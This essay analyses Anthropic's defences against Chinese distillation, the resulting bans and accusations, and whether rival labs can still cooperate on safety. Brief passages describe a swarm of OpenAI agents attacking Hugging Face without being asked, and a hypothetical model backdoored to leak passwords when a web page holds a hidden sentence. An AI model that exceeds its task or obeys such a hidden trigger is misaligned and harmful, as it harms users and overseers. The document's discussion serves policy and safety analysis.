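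Even with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, most blocked requests could be harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of every 10 million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 950 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, more than ten times the number of extraction attempts it blocks. Harmless requests would make up a much smaller share of those blocked if distillers sent more of the traffic or if the false-alarm rate were far below 0.1%. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the proportion of blocked requests that turn out to be harmless.

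### What the 90–99% figure measures

Anthropic based the figure it reported in October on "early evidence". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more precise measure, the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which Anthropic said was 10 to 100 times lower than before.

The two ends of that range would leave a distiller with very different amounts of data. On the low estimate, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained about 151 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 15 billion, not far below the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion. These figures are only a guide to scale, because only part of Alibaba's total was reasoning, but a large distiller might still tolerate a 90% cut.

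The measure also excludes Claude's final answers and the summaries of its reasoning, both of which matter to a distiller. In Anthropic's own programming experiment, a student model trained on summaries came within nine points of one trained on full traces. The measure doesn't cover data that laboratories have already collected, which the new defences can't remove. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a new technique that went undetected would make the defences look more effective than they are.

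Even so, a reduction of this size would be an achievement if it lasts. Lambert suggested in June that developers could not fully protect their models' reasoning without making the models less capable or giving up some business. Anthropic seems to be protecting much more of it, at some commercial cost. According to 许, it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

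Anthropic describes the lost revenue as meaningful but gives no figure. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus. At Opus prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $5 million and $25 million. Even ten trillion would bring in at most $250 million, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could not have kept all of that money, since distillers and resellers also use stolen cards.

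### Can the resale market be beaten?

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop distillation. He argues that distillation campaigns are an offshoot of the resale market, where many paying customers have no interest in training models. Their payments keep the resellers in business, and their conversations supply training data as a by-product. The June export controls on Fable 5 probably stopped distillation of that model, but only because they led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone. Uren expects resellers to adapt to anything less drastic.

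Uren thinks penalties against particular companies would be a better deterrent, but doubts that Washington will risk the trade relationship to impose them. In mid-June Reuters reported that the government had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

But a defence can succeed without closing the market. If distillers have to pay more for less useful data, they will train fewer models on it or take longer to do so. Anthropic's charges for blocked requests follow this logic. Uren also wrote in July, before Anthropic restricted conversation editing, and focused on what the government could do about access. The new limits instead make the full reasoning hard to get, even for a reseller with a valid account.

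Uren seems right about access. Identity checks and bans have made it less convenient, but Qian found Claude on sale at a steep discount after the checks began. Added expense and inconvenience may not deter a company such as Ant, which can afford to pay more, or a user who accepts worse service from a reseller. These obstacles have not completely stopped Chinese companies from using Claude.

It looks more promising against distillation, provided other developers do the same. Zhipu allegedly moved to a competitor's model when Fable's safeguards hindered it, and Anthropic warns that attackers will switch to models with weaker protection. Competitors have some reason to keep protection weak, because strong defences cost money and distillers are paying customers.

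Resale prices may offer an outside check on Anthropic's figures. If resellers depend on selling conversations, and those conversations now contain much less usable reasoning, the discount on Claude in China should shrink. If it doesn't, either resellers never depended that much on those sales or buyers still find the conversations worth having.

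## How have the bans and accusations affected trust on each side?

If Anthropic warned Alibaba that a common programming tool had a dangerous flaw, Alibaba's engineers would have to decide whether to believe it, as Anthropic's would if Alibaba sent the warning. Trust here consists of at least three beliefs: that the other side tells the truth, that it keeps its agreements, and that its concern about safety isn't a cover for competition. A company can hold one of these beliefs without the others. An Alibaba engineer might suspect Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese companies and still act on its warning, because the engineer can test the tool. But nobody can test in advance a promise to delay a dangerous model, so relying on one means believing that the other company keeps its word.

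Much of the evidence about Chinese views comes from officials and state media, who made some of their strongest statements in September 2026, while Beijing was preparing for talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. Such statements show the government's position, but they are weak evidence of what engineers at Chinese companies think. The actions of companies and individuals are often better evidence.

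### Official denials and a Chinese investigation

Chinese officials have repeatedly called the accusations false. In April the embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's claims as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) rejected the accusations on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions, and again on 9 September, the day after the American agencies' advisory.

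In its September statement, published in full in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The American agencies had called the same conduct "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

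Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out, in the introduction to its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, that the ministry's July statement flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but an American reader can't tell whether the ministry would stand by its denial if Anthropic published its records, or argue instead that everyone does it.

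The July statement included one factual argument, that Chinese companies release their models too soon after the American ones to have copied them. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the American agencies say was trained on Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. But a laboratory can add new data late in training, and Moonshot could have collected replies from older Claude models for much longer.

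The Chinese government evidently takes at least one of Anthropic's claims seriously. On 10 September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' conversations to Claude. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then began investigating both companies, according to people cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials went to the companies' offices and questioned executives and staff about how serious the leak was, according to Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026). They feared that military, police and company data had reached an American company in breach of Chinese data security rules. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other Chinese AI companies have started their own audits.

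The investigation doesn't contradict the Commerce Ministry's denial, which came the day before Anthropic made the claim about customers' data. It also isn't a finding against either company, and the press accounts seem to rely on the same unnamed sources. But the regulator probably wouldn't have questioned executives if it thought Anthropic had made the story up. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the regulator is not focusing on Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of a larger distillation campaign. This suggests that Chinese officials care more about Chinese data leaving the country than about the copying of Claude.

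The accused companies have given outsiders little information. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not reply to Global Times in June either, even though Chen and Zhang's (2026) article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, was sympathetic. Hostility to the Western press therefore can't fully explain the silence, and legal caution seems more likely.

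### Alibaba and the hidden code

Anthropic gave Chinese companies good reason to doubt its openness when it hid code in Claude Code to identify some users. A researcher who goes by Thereallo accused the company of "prompt steganography", which means hiding a message in the ordinary-looking text that accompanies a user's request, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*.

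In July a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code contained a "backdoor" that could send users' location and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropics Claude Code* lists the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Anthropic called the code an experiment, though that range spans 106 version numbers. "Backdoor" normally means a hidden way into a computer, so the word is a stretch for code that sends information out. But Anthropic admits that it put undisclosed tracking code on its customers' machines, which gives Chinese users reason to be wary even if they don't believe their government.

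Alibaba told its employees to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July. An insider confirmed to Caixin that the company had put Claude Code on its list of high-risk software (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). Employees had to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own AI assistant. Anthropic's policy already prohibited these employees from using Claude.

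Alibaba said it banned Claude Code for security reasons, which the hidden code makes plausible. But it may also have been retaliating, because the ban became public only about a week after Reuters reported Anthropic's accusation against it. Alibaba had a commercial motive too. TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* suggests that the order could promote Alibaba's own product, and adds that American technology companies have imposed similar bans on the internal use of Chinese tools.

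By September, Chinese suspicion had extended to Anthropic's privacy terms. Yuyuantantian, an outlet linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that the terms might let Anthropic give users' data to American intelligence agencies without formal legal procedures. According to InternetUA's *У Китаї заявили про ризики конфіденційності для користувачів ШІ компанії Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the outlet's evidence was that Anthropic had revised its privacy policy 13 times since 2023, told American intelligence agencies about technical indicators, and advertised threat-analysis jobs that favoured Chinese or Russian speakers with intelligence experience.

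None of this shows that Anthropic hands over customers' conversations. Developers routinely share technical indicators of attacks, and a company that investigates Chinese and Russian hackers will want people who can read their messages. Still, Yuyuantantian makes the same argument about Anthropic that Anthropic makes about Chinese-owned companies, namely that a government could get at their data.

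### Would a Western developer believe a Chinese laboratory?

The American complaint centers on deception. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused the Chinese operations of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. An American developer who believes this might reasonably ask whether a lab that lies to get access to Claude would also lie about safety. For example, when Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, other developers had to decide how much to trust the claim.

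The answer depends partly on how common false accounts are among laboratories that are otherwise honest. Suppose an American engineer starts out 80% confident that a certain laboratory reports its safety work truthfully. Suppose also that 60% of truthful laboratories would use false accounts, because their rivals do, and 90% of untruthful ones would (invented figures). On learning that this laboratory used them, the engineer should lower the 80% to

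$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.73,$$

or 73%. If only 10% of truthful laboratories would do such a thing, the same calculation gives about 31%. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of using unauthorised access, which suggests that the practice is fairly ordinary there. That makes it less informative about any one laboratory's honesty on other subjects.

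The alleged treatment of customers is more damaging. If Moonshot secretly answered Kimi users with Claude's replies, it misled people who were relying on it. That resembles misreporting a safety test more closely than evading a competitor's ban does. Anthropic faces a similar problem because it briefly placed hidden limits on Fable 5.

Published weights reduce the need for trust. FAR.AI could test for itself how easily Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals could be overcome, so nobody had to rely on Moonshot's description of them. An outsider can run similar tests on Claude through its API, but Anthropic controls access and can change the model. Neither company's rivals can easily check the training data, including whether Moonshot removed what it said it removed.

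Many American businesses are comfortable with Chinese models. MOFCOM cites nearly 200 American start-ups that urged Washington not to cut off access to these models, and the search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But a business can run an open model on its own computers without trusting the developer with its data. Similarly, ByteDance engineers who subscribe to Claude find it useful but may still think poorly of Anthropic.

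### Whose agreements?

Some companies broke Anthropic's terms, then came back under new names after it banned them. This has given Western developers reason to doubt that those companies keep agreements. Coming back is stronger evidence than the original violation because a banned company can't plausibly claim it overlooked the rules.

The Chinese government considers the rules themselves unfair. In September the Commerce Ministry complained that certain American AI companies abused their competitive position by imposing terms such as "broad geographic restrictions". In Chinese, the ministry called these *bàwáng tiáokuǎn*, roughly "overlord clauses", a common expression for one-sided terms that a powerful seller forces on its customers. A Chinese manager who sees Anthropic's terms this way may not feel dishonest evading them.

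This is a poor defence of false accounts, since Anthropic doesn't owe anyone its product. But it does make the evasion weaker evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would treat a safety agreement. Anthropic writes its terms alone, and the customer clicks to accept them. If Anthropic and Moonshot agreed to warn each other a week before publishing a dangerous software flaw, both would have helped write the agreement and both would lose something if it collapsed.

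Chinese-owned companies also have reason to doubt American commitments. In September 2025, Anthropic immediately barred its Chinese-owned customers, whether or not they had misused its services. Anthropic may have been within its rights, but a customer that had built a product on Claude would probably hesitate to depend on the company again.

Governments can also force companies to break their promises. In June 2026, Washington gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut foreigners off from Fable 5, an order that would have overridden any assurance Anthropic had given foreign customers. Anthropic defends its ownership rule by arguing that Beijing could likewise give a Chinese-owned company an order it could not refuse. Managers on both sides might therefore think well of their counterparts but doubt that those counterparts would be free to keep an agreement.

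### Safety or competition?

Chinese critics mostly treat Anthropic's talk of safety as a cover for commercial or national rivalry. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing "an industry monopoly under the pretext of cracking down on distillation". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic had not accused SenseTime at the time, but did so in September.

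Anthropic contributed to this view on 14 May 2026, when Trump was about to hold talks in Beijing, by publishing a policy paper on two possible futures for AI in 2028. In one, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of rules and standards. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and objected that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue.

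Anthropic would reply that an American lead is a safety measure. It warned in a paper that if China caught up, AI could enable mass surveillance and AI safety monitoring would suffer, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*. New Kerala's *Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing US Tech, Raising Security Alarms* reports that the company had also warned in February that authoritarian governments could use copied models for cyberattacks and disinformation. On this view, the same policy serves both safety and competition, so its commercial benefit to Anthropic doesn't prove that the company's safety concern is false.

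Some American observers are sceptical too. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the company's position on China in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer, and objects that Anthropic's paper offers only two futures, one democratic and one authoritarian. Ding welcomes Anthropic's stated wish to engage China on AI safety, but argues that if that wish is genuine, the company should acknowledge that the tighter chip controls it wants would undermine cooperation.

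Anthropic gave up revenue by adopting its ownership rule, which a purely commercial company might not do, but the rule also made Claude harder to copy. The lost revenue therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic was motivated by safety. Helping a Chinese competitor with safety would be stronger evidence, because Anthropic would gain little commercially from it.

American officials can make it harder for Chinese companies to believe the safety argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Bessent doesn't speak for Anthropic, but the government he serves has taken up Anthropic's complaint.

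Westerners have reason to be similarly suspicious of Beijing's appeals for cooperation. In a single statement, the Commerce Ministry offered professional dialogue on AI risks, threatened countermeasures and defended open access to "global AI resources". An American official could read the offer as a request to keep the models available. Chen and Li also cite unnamed experts who warn that restricting exchanges between countries would damage safety testing. The warning is sensible, but American readers will probably discount it because it appears in a state newspaper's attack on American policy.

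### Criticism of the laboratories within China

Chinese readers could learn from their own press that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding users' conversations into Claude. Caixin's Du Zhihang reported the claim without endorsing it, alongside the Commerce Ministry's denial of the distillation charge.

A more opinionated response came from an anonymous WeChat account, whose essay Huxiu republished as *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), or "The founders of China's large models are politically stupid". The writer is critical of Anthropic and complains, among other things, that the company uses the single label "distillation attack" for three different things. Training a competing model on Claude's replies is closest to a breach of contract. Opening accounts with stolen cards and credentials is fraud. Secretly sending customers' requests abroad misleads the customers and may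 break data rules, but need not involve distillation.

The distinction is useful because a Chinese company that accepts the label may end up defending all three practices when it meant to defend only the first. The writer praises the Commerce Ministry for disputing the meaning of distillation and not the facts, although the ministry also denied the facts.

The essay criticizes the founders just as sharply. It says they think of themselves as competitors in a global technical race, while their American rivals see them as participants in a national strategy. They expected copying Claude to lead, at worst, to bans or a lawsuit. Their engineers checked whether the accounts worked and the connection was stable, but not what customers might upload. As a result, the essay argues, they risked a national security leak for some training examples. It proposes that a company shouldn't adopt a practice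 if it couldn't prove its innocence once the practice became public.

The writer describes ByteDance as the exception. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff on 6 August that the company's AI unit would not rely on distillation, even if that left it temporarily behind. The writer attributes this to ByteDance's experience with TikTok, which taught the company how a business dispute can become a national security case. Liang Rubo, its chief executive, denied that outside pressure was the reason and said the company wanted to build strong technical foundations.

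Anthropic's list of seven laboratories doesn't include ByteDance, which is consistent with the story but doesn't prove it. ByteDance had also reportedly been reimbursing engineers for Claude subscriptions that Anthropic's rules prohibit. A Western developer deciding whether to trust ByteDance would have to consider that it seems to follow one rule while ignoring another.

A writer for Huxiu expects customers to start asking whether a developer can prove where its training data came from, as well as how good its model is. If they do, Chinese laboratories will have a commercial reason to open their records to auditors, which could also help Western developers believe them.

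### Researchers of Chinese origin

Anthropic has lost at least one researcher, Yao Shunyu, partly because of how it talks about China. Yao joined the company from physics in October 2024 (Yao 2025, *My infant year as an AI researcher*). Yao resigned on 19 September 2025, 15 days after Anthropic announced the ownership rule, and joined Google DeepMind ten days later.

Yao attributes about 40% of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", and singles out a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Yao doesn't name the announcement, but the timing suggests it was the one about the ownership rule. The other 60% involved internal matters that Yao could not disclose. Yao objected to the language, and the post doesn't discuss who should be allowed to buy Claude.

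Yao thought that most people at Anthropic would also disagree with the phrase, and still considered the company one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI. Although one resignation can't establish how Chinese researchers in general feel, it shows that a company can alienate people who know and like its staff, including some who might otherwise help it communicate with Chinese laboratories.

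In June 2026, the US government's order covered Anthropic's employees without American citizenship as well as its foreign customers. A Chinese researcher might well find that more alarming than a blog post. Anthropic objected to the order, so any resentment should be directed mainly at the government.

### Bans, chips and wider rivalry

The bans are only one source of distrust. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, nearly three years before the ownership rule, and the two governments also quarrel over trade, Taiwan and espionage. In its September statement, China's Commerce Ministry was mainly concerned with the threat of sanctions. It also complained three times about an American monopoly on computing power, but only once about geographic restrictions in user agreements.

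Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all operate under the same chip controls, so comparing them helps separate the causes of distrust. Yao left Anthropic for another American-owned laboratory, and Caixin's account of Alibaba's order mentions only Anthropic's products. Both cases suggest a cause specific to Anthropic, but neither clearly points to the ownership rule. Yao objected to the company's language and Alibaba to hidden code, and Anthropic could have avoided both while keeping the rule.

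The rule's effect on trust is harder to separate from that of Anthropic's lobbying. Within about a year, the company called for strong export controls, accused Chinese competitors before the Senate and barred Chinese-owned customers. An engineer at Alibaba who distrusts Anthropic may not know which of these caused the distrust.

Distrust on the American side also has mixed causes. A developer who fears that Chinese law can force a company to hand over data would do so even if nobody had ever copied Claude. The distillation allegations add a complaint about the conduct of particular laboratories. Those laboratories could answer the complaint by letting someone examine their records, but they can do much less about the law.

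A survey could also ask staff at Chinese companies about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately. If they distrusted all three equally, chip controls and the wider rivalry would be the more likely explanation. If they distrusted Anthropic much more, researchers could ask whether they would believe its warning about a software flaw, expect it to keep a confidential agreement, and accept that it cared about safety. An engineer who would believe only the warning might still be willing to talk to Anthropic.

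## Can companies that bar and accuse each other still talk about safety?

Chinese and Western AI developers rarely discussed safety directly even before the ownership rule, so the rule had little contact to disrupt. The best-known talks took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to meet people from Tsinghua University and Chinese state institutions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of a Financial Times report. The governments knew about the meetings, but the public learned of them only in January 2024.

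ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu took no part in the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Western companies talked to Chinese academics and state-backed experts, but apparently to nobody who trained a commercial Chinese model. The agenda looks dated, since Firstpost (2024) lists the spread of misinformation among the main concerns.

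In May 2024 one Chinese developer, Zhipu, joined 15 other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in voluntary safety commitments that the British and South Korean governments had arranged for a summit in Seoul. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities and to "work toward information sharing", but the commitments did not oblige Zhipu and Anthropic to speak to each other.

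### Contact since the ownership rule

No direct safety talks between a Chinese developer and OpenAI or Anthropic appear to have become public since September 2025. The closest equivalent is a visit by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group that doesn't develop frontier models. Citing a Politico article, Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that Concordia staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026 on China's approach to AI safety. American researchers mostly asked Concordia questions that Chinese developers could have answered themselves: whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

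Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's questions, but it may still have had such meetings. If it has had fewer than its competitors, its ownership rule may be one reason, since OpenAI and Google don't seem to have one. But Concordia has engaged with both companies even though they exclude mainland China and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying.

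Governments have meanwhile started talking more. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that their countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, with little result (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but China's commerce ministry called the 2026 talks their first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). In the same week, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on making biological weapons with AI, and later build a global alert system.

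There is no good evidence that contact between companies fell after September 2025. There was almost no contact before then, and a private phone call might never become public. Chinese companies were already missing from Geneva two years before Anthropic adopted the ownership rule, so the rule cannot explain their absence. It could still be preventing contact that would otherwise have begun as the risks grew, but that is much harder to show.

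### Testing each other's models

A ban needn't stop two companies from testing each other's models, though that is where it most obviously gets in the way. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms, but said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests on each other's models.

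Anthropic could offer a Chinese laboratory something similar if export law allowed it, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Without such an offer, a Chinese researcher can study Claude only by breaking Anthropic's terms, which makes the findings awkward to report. Suppose a Moonshot engineer discovers through a reseller's account that Claude will help with a dangerous virus if asked in a certain way. To report this, the engineer would have to admit using an account that Moonshot was not supposed to have. Anthropic might fix the flaw and then cite the account in its next threat report. An engineer who foresees this will probably not report the flaw.

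Western developers have no such problem with Chinese open-weight models. FAR.AI did not need a Moonshot account to test Kimi K3.1 Pro. The obstacle therefore mainly stops warnings from China to the United States.

Two companies could partly work around the lack of access to each other's models by agreeing on a set of test questions. Each would run them on its own model and share the scores, but would have to trust the scores the other reported.

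### The risk of being seen to meet

Managers may also avoid a foreign rival because a meeting could get them into trouble at home. In July 2026 a commission that advises the US Congress on China visited the country for the first time in seven years. It could not get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading technology companies. Analysts quoted in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) thought Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy.

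The delegation arrived as American officials were accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. A Chinese company would probably have gained little by briefing a body that reports to Congress while Congress was considering sanctions, though it might still talk to another developer's safety team. Some of the caution also predates the ownership rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States.

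American companies face legal risks even when they talk to one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, Anthropic's chief executive warns that some kinds of coordination among companies in democratic countries are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The usual worry is competition law. With a Chinese partner, companies would also have to consider export controls and, if Congress passes one of the distillation bills, sanctions.

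OpenAI still received Concordia's staff a month after the American agencies' advisory, without any obvious penalty. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who argued before the September summit that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement and only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI was a risk to both countries. An official channel for reporting incidents would help create that space, because a company that shared a warning would be doing what its own government does. The US has proposed such a channel, but China had not said whether it accepted when Stanciuc described the proposal in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal did not cover chip controls, which China wants loosened.

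### Questions that look like spying

Asking a competitor about safety can also be a good way to learn how it works. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can control it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

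Helen Toner's point that safety information overlaps little with trade secrets therefore doesn't hold for every subject. If Anthropic won't publish this evidence for fear of helping rivals, Moonshot has equally good reason not to tell Anthropic how much AI speeds up Moonshot's research.

Some American supporters of dialogue have made the suspicion worse. In July 2026, former officials argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They may have wanted to persuade sceptics in Washington, but their argument also gives Chinese companies a reason to avoid such talks.

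How much a safety discussion reveals depends on its subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares four areas of technical safety work on whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It identifies verification mechanisms (ways to check that someone is keeping an agreement) and shared protocols as promising areas. Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are riskier because they can involve national security information.

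For example, Anthropic and Moonshot could agree on how quickly to acknowledge a report of a jailbreak and whom to contact at night without learning anything about each other's training. Comparing which steps in growing a pathogen their models got right would be far more useful to a weapons maker, and possibly to a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues' distinction suggests starting with the procedure for sending a warning, even if the companies can't yet agree on what to include in one.

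### Disclosures and lobbying

A Chinese company might worry that anything it admits to Anthropic will turn up in testimony to Congress. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic, describing the ownership rule and urging senators to keep advanced chips from China. Earlier that year, in an interview listed by Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*, Amodei discussed both DeepSeek's models producing information about bioweapons and tightening export controls. One developer might share a test result like that privately with another, but it isn't public whether Anthropic also told DeepSeek.

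Amodei's essay of September 2026 again mixed the two subjects, calling for cooperation with China on slowing AI development and asking Washington to keep withholding chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that three Chinese researchers criticised this combination in the state newspaper Global Times. One, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual help while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The newspaper chose the speakers, but Amodei did ask for both cooperation and chip restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that a follow-up essay backs three bills, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

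The fear has less support in the case of private disclosures. Anthropic based its distillation allegations mainly on its own records and on what other companies had seen, not on anything a Chinese laboratory had told it in confidence. No developer is publicly known to have used a rival's confidential safety disclosure against that rival, although this may only be because there have been so few disclosures. A confidentiality agreement would help, but it couldn't protect Anthropic's copy of a disclosure from a congressional subpoena. A Chinese company that wanted more protection could share information anonymously through an intermediary such as Concordia.

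### Why exclusion may matter less than it seems

Bans and safety talks arguably have little to do with each other. OpenAI had already left China off its list of supported countries when it went to Geneva in 2023. Rivals have shared safety ideas in much worse circumstances. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke openly about the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would do the same.

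Rivals may also need each other's warnings more than friends do, because friends have other ways to learn about dangers. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese models to soon match the American ones that found software flaws experts had missed for decades. In summer 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei writes that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese laboratories training agents would presumably like to know the early signs of such incidents.

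Western companies can need Chinese developers too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked the company's attempts to defend itself. The company used an open Chinese model instead. However, METR published an investigation of the attack, so a Chinese developer can learn much about it without contacting OpenAI. Private contact matters most for information that is too dangerous or too urgent to publish.

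Enforcement might even make agreements easier to trust. A company has reason to keep a safety agreement when

$$p \times c > g,$$

where $g$ is what it would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, $p$ is the chance that its partner would find out, and $c$ is what it would then lose. Suppose that concealing a flaw would save a laboratory $2 million, and that losing its partner's future warnings would cost it $10 million (invented figures). It should keep the agreement if the chance of detection is above 20%. Anthropic's skill at linking accounts to companies suggests that it could raise $p$, at least for breaches that leave traces on its own systems.

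The ownership rule has no effect on $c$, because it excludes a Chinese-owned company however well the company behaves. Once a laboratory has lost access to Claude, Anthropic can use exclusion as an incentive only if it first offers something it could later withdraw, such as supervised access for safety tests. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. It argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get an agreement that binds both sides. The threat works only if Washington is prepared to hold back the restrictions when China agrees.

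### Warning a Chinese developer about a flaw

Suppose Anthropic downloads an open-weight model from Moonshot and discovers that the model sends its user's passwords to an outside address whenever it reads a web page containing a certain hidden sentence. Thousands of companies use the model, and Anthropic decides to warn Moonshot. The table shows what could interfere at each step.

| Step | A ban | An accusation | A law |
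|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finds the flaw | No | No | Not at present |
| Anthropic contacts Moonshot | No, a warning isn't a sale | Staff may not want to be seen helping an accused company | Lawyers must check export rules and any sanctions |
| Moonshot checks the warning | No | Moonshot may suspect a trap, but can run the test | Moonshot may have to tell the Chinese government |
| Moonshot repairs the model | Only if the repair uses Claude's outputs | Moonshot may refuse help that could look like an admission | Sanctions could forbid hands-on help |
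| Users install the new version | No | Users may dismiss the warning as an attack on a competitor | No |

Anthropic's regional policy doesn't cover the email. American export rules on hacking tools exempt vulnerability disclosure, but officials wrote them with ordinary software in mind, so Anthropic's lawyers would have to decide whether a model's behaviour qualifies, which might take a few days. If Moonshot were under blocking sanctions, the lawyers might also want advice from the Treasury, which could take much longer.

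Moonshot's lawyers might be just as cautious, because Anthropic has accused Moonshot of fraud and any reply to Anthropic's email could become evidence. But Moonshot's engineers wouldn't need to trust Anthropic. They could put the sentence on a test page and see what their model did.

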